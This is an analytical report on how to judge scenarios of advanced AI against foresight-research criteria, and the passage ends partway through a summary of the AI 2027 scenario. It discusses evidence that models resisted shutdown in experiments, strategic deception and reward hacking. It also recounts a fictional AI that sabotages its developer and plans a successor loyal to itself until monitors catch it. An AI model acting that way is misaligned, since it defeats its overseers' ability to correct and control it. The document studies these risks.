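# How well do published scenarios of advanced AI meet the quality criteria of foresight research?

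## What a scenario is and what makes one good

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold and what would cause it, usually as a narrative. Companies, armed forces, ministries and climate scientists write scenarios to prepare for events they cannot predict. Since 2019, many authors have written scenarios about how advanced artificial intelligence could arrive, take power from people or transform the economy. Some of these have shaped public debate. Foresight research, the study of how to think systematically about possible futures, is decades older than these AI scenarios and has criteria for telling a good scenario from a poor one.

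The word "scenario" comes from the theatre and the cinema. Herman Kahn, who analysed nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, adopted it after Hollywood had moved on to "screenplay". *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) repeats an account that Kahn liked the word's emphasis on making a story. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points. In their description, a scenario writer has to answer how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research* (Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller, 2015) still recommends this description. Writers can easily neglect the second question by telling a story to its end without showing where someone could have changed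 its course.

### Scenarios, forecasts and sets

A forecast states what somebody expects to happen, ideally with a probability and a date. "There is a 30% chance that an AI system will run a national power grid by 2035" is a forecast, and in 2035 anyone can check whether it happened. One check proves little, but over a long record, events to which a good forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A scenario is a story about how something could happen, such as how an AI system came to run the grid, who gave it control and why nobody took that control back. It can be useful even if the events never happen, because readers may learn which decisions matter.

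A scenario is harder to distinguish from a forecast once it includes dates. An author who sets the handover in March 2031 may intend the date only as illustrative detail, but readers can reasonably take it as a prediction, and some authors do intend it as one. The forecast and the scenario then need separate judgement, because the forecast's accuracy doesn't determine how instructive the scenario is.

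A scenario set is several scenarios that their authors built together as real alternatives to one another. Whether a scenario must belong to a set is a matter of some dispute. Spaniol and Rowland tried to settle what scholars mean by the word by searching the literature on scenario planning, back to 1967, for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, kept the 77 that really were definitions, counted the words that recurred in them and sorted those words into six groups. The result is a definition in six parts, which they turn into a series of yes-or-no questions:

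1. Is it about the future?
2. Is it about external forces, meaning events and conditions largely beyond the control of the people who will use it?
3. Is it a narrative description?
4. Is it plausible?
5. Is it part of a systematically prepared set?
6. Does it differ in a meaningful way from the others in the set?

A text must pass each question in order to reach the next. A single story, however good, passes the first four but fails the fifth.

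It seems reasonable to call a single story a scenario but count the lack of alternatives as a real defect, because readers have nothing to compare it with and can easily mistake one vivid future for the one that will happen. Membership of a set is the least prominent part of the definition. Words about sets and differences made up 80 of the 378 occurrences that Spaniol and Rowland sorted, or 21%, while words about the future and the outside world made up 45%. Their method also records how scholars talk, which doesn't prove that sets work better than single stories. Most of those scholars belong to one tradition, intuitive logics, in which a group builds scenarios through discussion and causal reasoning instead of computer simulation. *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) examined about 70 scenario studies from many fields, assumed that no correct definition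 exists, and applied its classification to both single scenarios and sets.

### Exploratory and normative scenarios

An exploratory scenario describes what could happen, while a normative scenario describes how people could reach a future they want. The European POSSUM project, one of van Notten and colleagues' examples, was normative. Its researchers set goals for sustainable transport by 2020 and then worked out strategies to reach them. Foresight researchers call this backcasting because the reasoning runs backwards from the goal. Shell's 2001 global scenarios, *Business Class* and *Prism*, were exploratory.

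Van Notten and colleagues concede that one could fairly call every scenario normative, since each reflects its authors' interpretations and interests, although some writers hold that exploratory scenarios are free of human values. The two kinds differ mostly in what the author sets out to do. "Governments would never agree to that" is a serious objection to an exploratory story in which governments agree. It has less force against a normative story, whose author undertook only to show that a course of action is possible and where it leads. A normative story still fails if one of its steps is impossible. Some stories are harder to classify because they look exploratory, but every turn of events favours a policy the author already supports. In those cases it helps to ask whether the author started from the present or from the preferred outcome.

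### Six criteria

Researchers have not agreed on a list of quality criteria, as Kuusi and colleagues note. Six criteria cover most of what a reader needs to judge a narrative about AI. The table gives a question for each, with examples from one imaginary exercise in which an energy ministry wants to know how AI systems might come to run its country's power grid by 2035.

| Criterion | Question to put to the text | An example that passes | An example that fails |
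|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could each step happen, given what people know now, and does each actor have a reason to take it? | Software already balances one region. After two winters without a fault, the operator extends it to the country. | Every operator hands over control on the same afternoon, for no stated reason. |
| Internal consistency | Do any of the assumptions or events contradict one another? | Chips stay scarce, so the operator runs one small system and keeps its engineers. | Chips stay scarce until 2035, yet by 2032 every substation runs a large model of its own. |
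| Explicit uncertainty | Do the authors name the unknowns that matter most, and show what changes if they turn out differently? | "All this depends on insurers. If they refuse to cover automated control, engineers keep the final say." | "The future may, of course, turn out differently." |
| Challenge | What do the intended readers take for granted, and does the story give them cause to doubt it? | The ministry assumes that engineers could always take back control. By 2033 they have retired, and nobody has trained successors. | The ministry already spends heavily against cyberattacks. The story is about a cyberattack. |
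| Differentiation | Do the scenarios in the set differ in structure? | In one, a foreign supplier runs the grid. In another, households make their own power and the grid shrinks. | The same handover happens in 2029, in 2032 or in 2035. |
| Traceability | Can a reader follow the authors from assumptions and sources to the story? | The authors derive the date of the handover from past fault rates and mark which figures are guesses. | The handover comes in March 2031, with no explanation of the date. |

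A scenario is plausible if its events could happen, given what is known. Researchers differ on how much this requires. According to Kuusi and colleagues, many futurists call a future possible if it contradicts neither the laws of nature nor what human beings are able to do, a standard that admits almost any future. Kuusi and colleagues themselves want a causal chain that links the future to present evidence, even if the evidence is only a weak signal, and they call a future without such a link an "abstract possibility". In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) likewise ask for enough evidence to make a scenario "occurrable", and they distinguish this from whether it is probable, consistent or desirable.

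A believable scenario also gives its actors motives. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that generates scenarios, which required defining for a computer what makes an event believable. Under its definition, an actor must be able to take a step and must have a reason to take it. The reason can be that the step serves the actor's aims, responds to something another actor did, or prepares for a later step that does one of these. Motives are a particular difficulty in stories about AI, because one of the actors is often a machine whose aims the author has to supply. If an AI system in a story seizes power, the story should explain what its aim was and how it came to have that aim.

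Internal consistency is a narrower criterion, which requires only that a scenario's assumptions and events do not contradict one another. Even a fairy tale can meet it. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented, simplified oil crisis. A cartel of producers imposes an embargo and then falls apart, but the embargo remains in force although nobody is left to maintain it. Each event is believable when it happens, but the resulting situation is contradictory. Such contradictions are hard to spot in long narratives, because the conflicting assumptions may be forty pages apart and the number of pairs to compare grows quickly. Ten assumptions make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, which is one reason some teams use formal methods to check consistency.

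Two terms help explain explicit uncertainty. A driving force is a factor that influences events, such as computing power or rivalry between states. A critical uncertainty is a driving force that greatly affects the outcome and whose course nobody knows. *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, by Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, sets out in eight stages the routine that intuitive logics uses to find critical uncertainties. Participants write down driving forces, first alone and then together, and group them into clusters. They define two extreme but believable outcomes for each cluster. Then they plot the clusters on a chart of impact against predictability and pick the two that combine the highest impact with the lowest predictability. Two outcomes for each of these two clusters give four combinations, and the group writes a scenario for each.

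A single narrative can meet this criterion without a chart, but its author has to say which few things the story depends on and what would follow if they turned out differently. A general disclaimer is not enough, because it applies equally well to every statement about the future and doesn't show where this particular story is fragile.

Differentiation applies only to sets of scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues use a definition from Wilson, an earlier writer on scenario planning, which requires the scenarios to differ in structure and not merely vary one base case. Many sets consist of a good, a middling and a bad version, or a fast, a medium and a slow one. These deserve suspicion because the versions may share every causal assumption even when their endings are far apart. If those assumptions are wrong, every scenario in the set is wrong. The program in *Polyscene* is more lenient than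 the definition it starts from, because it counts two scenarios as different whenever their chosen driving forces end in different states, regardless of what led there.

Traceability means that a reader can follow how the authors got from assumptions and sources to the story. The reader should be able to see which developments the authors considered, how they thought one would affect another, why they combined them as they did, and why they stopped at the number of scenarios they did. Traceability matters most to people who did not help develop the scenarios, because they can learn only from the text which figures came from data and which were guesses.

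Footnotes do not guarantee that a scenario is traceable, and even a traceable scenario can be unsound. Kuusi and colleagues criticise studies that cite many facts and trends in favour of one future and leave out similar facts that point elsewhere. They say such work should not be called futures research. A narrative with three hundred references can have this fault, although good documentation makes it easier to find.

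### Where the lists disagree

Other researchers use different lists of criteria. Abdelwahed and colleagues include plausibility, internal consistency, challenge and differentiation, and add relevance, meaning that a scenario bears on the decision its reader faces. *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique* (Önkal and Dhami) uses completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency. Coherence and transparency correspond roughly to internal consistency and traceability, but challenge is missing. *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* (Dhami, Wicke and Önkal), which tests a technique from intelligence analysis, also uses completeness and relevance. *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025), written for crisis managers, adds creativity, which it presents as new to the field.

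These differences arise because scenarios serve different customers. An intelligence service wants its analysts to leave nothing out, so it ranks completeness high, while a board of directors wants help with a decision. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) goes furthest in emphasizing decisions, arguing that a good method should end in agreed actions, with named people responsible and a date for reporting back. That kind of usefulness is hard to grade in a scenario published for the general public, because its thousands of readers have different decisions to make. The part of the relevance criterion that still applies is that it should be clear whom the scenario is for.

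Creativity is not a reliable sign that a scenario will change its readers' beliefs, since a dull story about insurance contracts can change more of them than an inventive one about strange machines. Completeness conflicts with readability, and Spaniol and Rowland quote two earlier writers who warn that "If scenarios are too long, no one reads them". These problems don't make the other lists wrong, but any verdict that a scenario is "good" depends on the list used. In *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, for instance, Crawford and Wright (2022) graded how authors had worked as well as what they had written.

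### Challenge, and the reader it depends on

A scenario meets the criterion of challenge when it gives its intended readers reason to doubt something they take for granted. Challenging conventional thinking is one of three common objectives that Wright, Bradfield and Cairns (2013), in *Does the intuitive logics method*, draw from the literature, along with understanding causes better and improving decisions.

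The standard example comes from the oil company Shell, where intuitive logics was developed and whose planner Pierre Wack described the practice in two 1985 articles. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, Shell's planners wrote several scenarios in the early 1970s. In some, oil-producing states restricted supply. In another, no crisis came and growth continued. The planners also had a "surprise-free" scenario, the projection at the time, in which existing trends continued undisturbed. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's managers had already worked through a scenario in which the oil supply was disrupted.

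The planners' scenarios dealt with the revenues of producer states and the supply of oil. The surprise-free projection made the comfortable assumption that producers would go on selling as before, and the planners showed managers a believable world in which that assumption was false. This challenged the managers' thinking even though the scenarios did not cover or predict the war between Egypt and Israel that set off the embargo.

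The Shell episode is weak evidence that scenarios work, because it involves only one company and one crisis, and nobody can say what Shell would have done without the exercise. Wright, Cairns and colleagues warn in general terms that anecdotes of success are poor evidence for a method, and experiments on readers are better evidence.

The same story would have challenged few people in the oil ministries of the producing states, where restricting supply was an option under their own control. Challenge is a relation between a text and a reader. *Polyscene* has this built in: the analyst must tell the program what the organisation expects, and the program then accepts only scenarios that end differently. Given a company that expected the cartel to collapse, it would treat a united cartel as the challenging case. (The test is cruder than the idea, since a story can end where everyone expected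 and still upset its readers by the way it gets there.)

Whether an AI scenario challenges its readers depends on what they already believe. Consider a story of AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals people would not endorse make the most important decisions. The story would challenge an official who thinks of AI as office software. A researcher who has worried about takeover for ten years would find it congenial, and may admire it for that reason. Because a grader who chooses the intended reader afterwards can make almost any story pass, the grader has to name that reader before giving a mark and say what the reader believes, preferably using evidence such as official plans or surveys.

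Challenge also tends to conflict with plausibility. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns note that the standard routine tends to produce plausible but not very surprising scenarios, because participants reason forward from familiar causes and from issues already in the news. One remedy they describe is to work backwards from an extreme result for the organisation, such as a collapse in its income. The group asks what could cause that result, and then whether it could believably be more extreme. If not, the participants must write down why.

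### Plausible is not probable

A story can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose that it has ten steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is the product of these ten numbers:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of occurring. This holds even if the steps are not independent. With twenty such steps, the chance falls to about 1%. For a ten-step scenario to have even odds, each step would need a probability of about 93%. Every added detail that could fail to occur makes the whole scenario less likely, although detail often makes a story more convincing.

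The 11% is the probability of the whole story, and its ending can be more likely than that. If five mutually exclusive routes lead to the same ending and each has an 11% chance, the ending is more likely than not. A critic is therefore wrong to multiply the steps of one takeover story and conclude that takeover is improbable. An enthusiast is also wrong to conclude that the story will come true because each step is convincing. A low probability is not a defect in a scenario, because even an accurate account of the past ten years, told in the same detail, would have looked very improbable ten years ago.

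Adherents of the intuitive logics tradition hold that scenarios should not be assigned probabilities. They build scenarios by reasoning about causes rather than probabilities, and treat the members of a set as equally plausible. One argument for this is that a busy manager will drop a scenario labeled "10%" and prepare for the one labeled "60%", which turns the set back into a single forecast. Abdelwahed and colleagues leave likelihood out of their program for a related reason, which is to avoid favoring familiar futures over unfamiliar ones. An earlier IBM system, by contrast, scores its storylines by estimated likelihood.

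Wright, Cairns and colleagues point out that a probability has a firm basis when we can work it out in advance, as with dice, or estimate it from how often similar events have occurred. We can do neither for unique or unprecedented events, and the arrival of AI systems more capable than people seems to be a clear example.

The opposing view is that decision-makers need to weight scenarios. Another school of scenario work, probabilistic modified trends, focuses on probable futures. Kuusi and colleagues argue that an organisation should judge a future by multiplying its desirability by its probability, much as an investor multiplies a gain by the chance of making it. A ministry that can afford to prepare for only one of four dangers has to weigh them, and if nobody states the weights, it will rely on unexamined ones. Readers also easily mistake equal plausibility for equal probability, which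 is itself a numerical claim and usually a false one.

Kuusi and colleagues then qualify their proposal for futures that depend on what people do. For these, they would replace probability with accessibility, which is roughly the extent to which people can reach a future with the means they have. This matters especially for warnings, because a warning that persuades readers to act makes the future it describes less likely.

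Neither side has refuted the other, but the dispute matters less than it might for published AI narratives. A story offered only as something that could happen needs to be plausible, but it doesn't need a probability or a date. If the author says that events are *expected* to go this way, the story is a forecast and should include both, however rough, so that readers can judge it as one.

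## How published scenarios have been graded

Researchers have written much more about how to build scenarios than about how to judge ones that other people have published. *Designing solutions for uncertain futures* comes close to providing guidance on judging them, with a checklist for designers who need to choose suitable scenarios. The nearest precedent for grading AI narratives is a study by Crawford and Wright, who graded 213 of the hundreds of COVID-19 scenarios that consultancies, think tanks, universities and public bodies produced in the first half of 2020.

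### The pandemic scenarios

Wright and George Cairns argued in a 2020 article that these "mass-produced" scenarios were limited to what their writers knew at the time, took a global view of little use to any particular place, and addressed everyone instead of the communities affected. To test whether these criticisms were fair, Crawford and Wright had two raters grade the scenarios. The raters knew scenario planning but were unfamiliar with the 2020 article and the claims being tested.

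They collected scenarios between May and September 2020, starting from an archive at Strathclyde Business School, searching the web and writing to organisations. Some publishers had overwritten old scenarios, so they also recovered pages from the Internet Archive. This gave them 64 publications with 262 candidate scenarios. They then applied Spaniol and Rowland's six-part definition and excluded texts about the present and model forecasts with no story. Because many publishers had written only one scenario, they counted a single scenario as a set of one. That left 216 scenarios in 43 publications. The raters noticed that three apparent scenarios in one publication formed a single continuous story and that another publisher's four were really three, which reduced the total to 213.

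Each scenario's profile has eleven points, most of them from Crawford's 2019 typology of more than 100 dimensions. The first four points cover how the authors worked, and the other seven cover the text.

| Point | What the raters recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | Who wrote the scenario | 77% outsiders at arm's length, 12.7% mixed teams, 7% experts alone, 3.3% facilitators alone |
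| Decision-makers | Whether people with responsibility in the affected community took part | 5 publications, with 25 scenarios |
| Data collection | Desk research or group work | 45.1% desk research, 8.5% group work, 46.5% both |
| Revisited | Whether the authors came back to their scenarios | 5 organisations |
| Quantity | Scenarios per publication | From 1 to 48, most often 3 |
| Application | General or for a particular sector | 65.7% general |
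| Value | What could happen, or what somebody wants | 62.9% the former, 17.8% the latter, 19.2% both |
| Temporal nature | One moment or a chain of events | 85% one moment, 13.6% a chain |
| Complexity | How far the text develops its causes | 83.1% low |
| Data | Words, numbers or both | 66.7% words, 14.6% numbers, 18.8% both |
| Implications | Whether the text suggests what readers should do | 16 publications |

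"Arm's length" means that the authors worked independently of the people their scenario was about, had no recognised expertise in the field and were not there to run a workshop. More than half of the scenarios involved some group work, even in lockdown, though the consultants met mostly with each other. Physical distance alone therefore doesn't explain why so few of the people affected took part.

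The five exceptions involved Chinese port operators, American hospital managers, the regents of the University of Minnesota, education experts working with Minnesota's health department, and the Glasgow Chamber of Commerce. Their scenarios often use words like "patients", "students", "staff" and "port". The most common words in the 48 scenarios from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, include "countries", "global", "economy" and "oil". Crawford and Wright take this to suggest that outsiders overlook the people affected, but a company that writes about the world economy would probably use such words in any year.

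About three quarters of the scenarios were low in complexity and described a single moment in time. These consisted of a paragraph, some bullet points or a chart with a caption. Sets usually had three scenarios: a best case, a worst case and something in between. Larger sets were not always more varied. *Inside Higher Ed*, an American education publication, offered colleges fifteen scenarios for the autumn term and conceded that many overlapped.

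Few authors revisited their scenarios, even though the facts were changing weekly. PricewaterhouseCoopers issued a second report with new data but reprinted its two scenarios word for word. Kantar, a market research company, published new scenarios without mentioning its earlier ones.

These figures mostly count scenarios instead of publications, and the Economist Intelligence Unit alone supplied 23% of the sample, so one publisher's habits affect every percentage. The main result still holds without its 48 scenarios. If all of them belong in the arm's-length group, leaving them out lowers that group's share from 77% to about 70%. The figure for implications, however, is too low. Crawford and Wright report that only 7.5% of their dataset suggested any action, but they divided 16 *publications* by 213 *scenarios*. Sixteen of 43 publications is 37%, which is still a minority.

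The eleven points leave out several aspects of quality, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to borrow the method. Crawford and Wright used plausibility only to decide which scenarios to include, and applied it generously. None of the points covers internal consistency. The count of scenarios doesn't show whether they differ in structure, since a best, a middling and a worst case score the same as three structurally different futures. Crawford and Wright reasonably treat the large share of exploratory scenarios as a mark of quality, because exploring helps when little is certain, but an exploratory scenario can still confirm everything its readers believed. They also had no way to learn how any scenario had affected its readers, so "quality" in their results means agreement with practices that the foresight literature recommends.

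Asking every text the same questions, with raters who don't know which answer the researchers expect, carries over to AI scenarios. The emphasis on local participation carries over less well, because someone writing about a port can consult its operators, whereas a story about superintelligence affects more or less everybody.

### What graders find easy

Some criteria are easier to meet than others. Dhami and colleagues trained participants in the cone of plausibility technique and asked them what might happen within six months if the Turkish government banned Syrian refugees from entering the country. Participants wrote three scenarios on average: a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The scenarios were significantly more likely to rate highly on coherence than on completeness, relevance, plausibility or transparency.

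Internal consistency is the easiest of the five criteria for a short scenario to meet. It is harder for a long narrative, which has many more chances to contradict itself. In either case, a grader impressed by a scenario's consistency should check whether it also meets the other criteria.

Dhami and colleagues also found that the scenarios participants wrote first did better on relevance and transparency than later ones, but whether a scenario was the best or worst case made no difference. Perhaps people put their clearest thinking into the first scenario and write the rest just to complete the set. Önkal and Dhami also used migration when they later tested another technique, so it is unclear how far either result extends to technology. Still, it seems wise to read the last scenario in a set as closely as the first.

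Any grade also depends on who gives it. Curnin and colleagues drew their criteria from the foresight literature. Before applying the method to a collection of crisis scenarios, they had scholars and practitioners test whether different people would reach the same verdicts with it. Crawford and Wright's two raters coded separately, then met for several rounds until they agreed on everything. That removes careless errors, but a third rater might have resolved the disagreements differently.

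### Reviews of AI futures

Research on AI futures mostly sorts and criticises scenarios without grading them individually. In *Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke and Samuel Dylan Martin compared the assumptions behind seven takeover scenarios, such as how suddenly AI improves and whether one system takes over or many do. A grader needs this kind of list because two scenarios with the same ending can depend on quite different assumptions. The comparison doesn't settle whether those assumptions are believable. Shahar Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2019) reviews methods for thinking about AI futures, from fiction to role-play. Many one-paragraph pandemic scenarios came from group work, which suggests that a good method doesn't guarantee a good scenario.

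*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) comes closer to a verdict. It examines what academic writers take for granted about existential risk from AI, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ends people's control over their future. In September 2024 the researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of scholarly publications, and found 233 items, or 188 without duplicates. They discarded 78 after looking at the abstracts and another 29 after reading the papers. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81.

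Bareis and colleagues report that almost none of the 81 discuss the conditions under which dangerous AI would have to develop: chips, data centres, investment, ownership, regulation and relations between states. AI appears in them as a self-contained agent that simply grows more capable. The few exceptions they name include Thorstad, who argues that accelerating improvement would run into limits on hardware and research productivity, and Leggett, who compares runaway AI to an economic system that already pursues a single goal, the return on capital.

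Bareis and colleagues also complain that a considerable share of the papers explain loss of control by consciousness or sentience, without showing how a machine would acquire either or why it would need to. A machine could presumably disobey people without feeling anything. Many papers also attach probabilities and dates to events that nobody has observed, which the critics think makes guesses look more precise than they are. This complaint is partly right, but it applies better to numbers whose origin the reader cannot trace, because a rough number with its reasoning shown is easier to criticise than "likely".

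The review's biggest limitation for judging AI narratives is that Bareis and colleagues searched journal databases, which leave out nearly all the famous stories. Those appeared in blog posts, essays and books, or on their own websites. The search also misses everything published after September 2024. Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed work because they expected its arguments to be the most carefully checked, and they acknowledge that their databases don't cover every view in the field. Many of the 81 papers aren't scenarios. One is about how to deal with the risk that AI systems might suffer, so whether it mentions power stations is not a fair test of its quality.

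They also use phrases such as "almost no contribution" and "very widespread" instead of counts, which would have let readers judge how rare the exceptions are. They conclude that the futures in these papers are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritize, but their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Even if an argument is incomplete because it leaves out the chip supply, the chips may still exist. To show that a future is implausible, a critic has to show that something it depends on is unlikely, which Thorstad at least attempts.

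The questions at the end of the review are more useful than its verdict. Bareis and colleagues suggest asking whether an author expects AI to improve steadily, exponentially or only under certain conditions, who owns the infrastructure, whether the text shifts from discussing present AI to some undefined future kind, and what interest the author has in alarming readers. The last question helps identify bias but can't show whether the argument is right, since people with an interest in a conclusion are sometimes right. The others apply directly to a narrative. For example, if an AI system in a story runs on ten times today's computing power, somebody must have built and paid for the data centres.

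### Rating the evidence behind loss of control

Another way to grade takeover stories is to assess the evidence for each ability they give to AI systems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) did this using 19 experimental studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system, and they concentrate on systems that actively seek power. They used published accounts of how this could happen to identify eight properties that such a system would need.

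Three of the researchers scored each study on whether the experiment measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They marked each criterion "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. One "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, at least two marks of "reasonable" made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study found evidence against the property. Any other combination gave "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The researchers then combined the studies of each property and worked out how a stricter or more lenient rater would change the result.

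| Property | Meaning | Ratings of studies | Strict | Published | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans and acts on its own | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copies itself and keeps the copies running | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learns a goal that fits its training but leads it astray later | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
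| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in the way training rewards it | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows what it is and what situation it is in, and uses this | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
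| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The evidence for self-preservation earned a cautious grade despite a striking experiment. Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in invented crises in which they faced shutdown, and models acted to prevent it. Uuk and colleagues point out that the set-up left harmful action as the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal. A model may therefore have resisted shutdown to achieve that goal, with no particular interest in its own survival. Some models reasoned about what would be good for the organisation. The distinction matters to scenario writers because an AI system that resists shutdown only when it has no other way to pursue its goal needs a different plot from one that prepares for years.

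"Weakly plausible" describes the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues insist it is not a probability. Used to test scenarios, the ratings would be a strict version of Wiek and colleagues' requirement for evidence. A story set in 2032 can reasonably give its AI systems abilities that experiments in 2025 could barely detect, if it explains how those abilities developed. The ratings are most useful for separating the steps in a story that extend something researchers have observed from those the author had to invent.

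Each of the eight ratings changes under strict marking, lenient marking or both, and only strategic deception remains at least weakly plausible either way. The raters' actual disagreements are informative too. They gave marks on 75 items, and all three agreed on 60% of them. Two of the three agreed on nearly all the others. Picking any two raters at random, one would find the same mark about 73% of the time, which sounds comfortable. But 79% of all the marks were "proceed with caution". Raters who scattered their marks at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 64% of the time anyway. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

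κ = (0.729 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 0.24 is modest, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Uuk and colleagues also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.67, which suggests substantial agreement. AC1 is meant for lopsided marks like these. The two measures differ so much because raters who nearly always choose the middle mark will agree whether or not they have looked carefully. A more reassuring result is that one rater chose the top mark and another the bottom on only two of the 75 items. However, the three raters were not wholly independent, because they could all see language models' suggestions of possible weaknesses in the studies.

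The ratings cover AI systems available up to mid-2025, so by the end of 2026 they describe older models. This matters particularly for situational awareness, the only property rated implausible, because later models may easily pass tests that earlier ones failed. Uuk and colleagues also left out what they call passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions because of competition or convenience, so their ratings offer little help with scenarios in which AI systems never rebel. The researchers did not calculate an overall rating, because nobody knows how the eight properties combine or whether all eight together would be enough.

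The selected studies may overstate the risks, because the selection favoured influential studies and alarming results attract more attention than null ones. The evidence may also understate the most dangerous abilities, because some tests would be irresponsible to run, such as releasing a self-replicating AI system to see whether it spreads. Strong evidence of these abilities may therefore come too late to be useful.

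### A procedure for the AI narratives

No published study appears to have scored the best-known AI narratives on each criterion separately, so the grades in the sections below are one grader's reasoned judgements, based on the six criteria and a procedure that anyone can repeat. Unlike Crawford and Wright, this report had no second rater.

Grading challenge begins with identifying the intended reader and what that reader believed at the time of publication. The authors' statements and the place of publication usually show who the intended reader was. Some narratives have two audiences, such as officials and AI researchers. If different things would surprise them, challenge needs a separate grade for each audience.

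The next step is to list the assumptions the story depends on. These include technical assumptions, such as how much automated AI research speeds up progress, and those that Bareis and colleagues found missing from academic papers: who supplies the chips, electricity and money, and who gives permission. Comparing the assumptions in pairs exposes contradictions that a reader absorbed in the plot will miss. Short scenarios pass on coherence easily, so a general impression that the story makes sense isn't enough for a pass.

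The grader then gives each criterion one of three grades and cites a passage to support it. *Met* means the text satisfies the criterion wherever the story depends on it. *Partly met* means the text does so for some of the important assumptions or events but not others. *Not met* means the text never does so, or another passage undoes it. Suppose a story names the supply of chips as its greatest unknown, but chips are plentiful in every version of events. Explicit uncertainty is partly met, because the story identifies its critical uncertainty but doesn't show what would change if chips were scarce. If something is absent, the grader cites the place where the story needed it.

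Graders are tempted to choose the middle grade, as shown by the fact that 79% of the marks were "caution". Anyone who gives a "partly met" should have to say exactly what is missing. If they can't name anything specific, the grade is probably wrong.

Plausibility depends on what people know, and knowledge of AI changes quickly, so a scenario is fairly judged by what its authors could have known when they published it. Later events affect only the grade for the accuracy of any forecasts in the text. Companion documents count towards traceability if the authors published them with the story and readers can easily find them. A single story gets no grade for differentiation. Two endings that branch from the same opening count as a set, but the grader must consider how much of their structure they share.

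The grades are not added into a total score because a total would treat the criteria as equally important. A scenario could then pass five criteria and score well despite a contradiction at the step on which the whole story depends.

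## AI 2027: one detailed forecast with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research, reach superintelligence around the end of 2027, and then either lose control of it or narrowly keep it. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean came from AI safety and policy work, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. The website has had nearly a million visitors, according to Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, a critical newsletter article.

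### The story

AI 2027 uses two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain trains each of its AI systems mainly to help build the next. The scenario measures this help with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of all AI progress and extra computing power for the rest, so overall progress speeds up by less than the multiplier.

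| Date in the story | Best system | Multiplier | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems, fails at long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly matches top experts at running experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Outperforms the best human programmers, fast and cheaply |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Does most of the research; few people still contribute |
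| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Outperforms any human at AI research |

By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. Together they make algorithmic progress only 50 times faster, because the company has too few chips to run all the experiments the copies think of.

China joins the race in mid-2026, when its leader starts merging the country's AI companies into one project around DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. American officials then tie OpenBrain more closely to the military, and both governments come to believe they would lose the race if they slowed down.

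Meanwhile OpenBrain trains its systems to complete hard tasks and, to a lesser extent, to be honest. It can test whether an answer is honest or merely convincing only in narrow areas. After this training, Agent-4 wants to succeed at research and regards the company's rules as a nuisance. When OpenBrain has it work on a successor, Agent-4 plans to make that successor loyal to itself. Monitoring systems detect signs of sabotage, and a whistleblower leaks the warning memo to the *New York Times*. In October, a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

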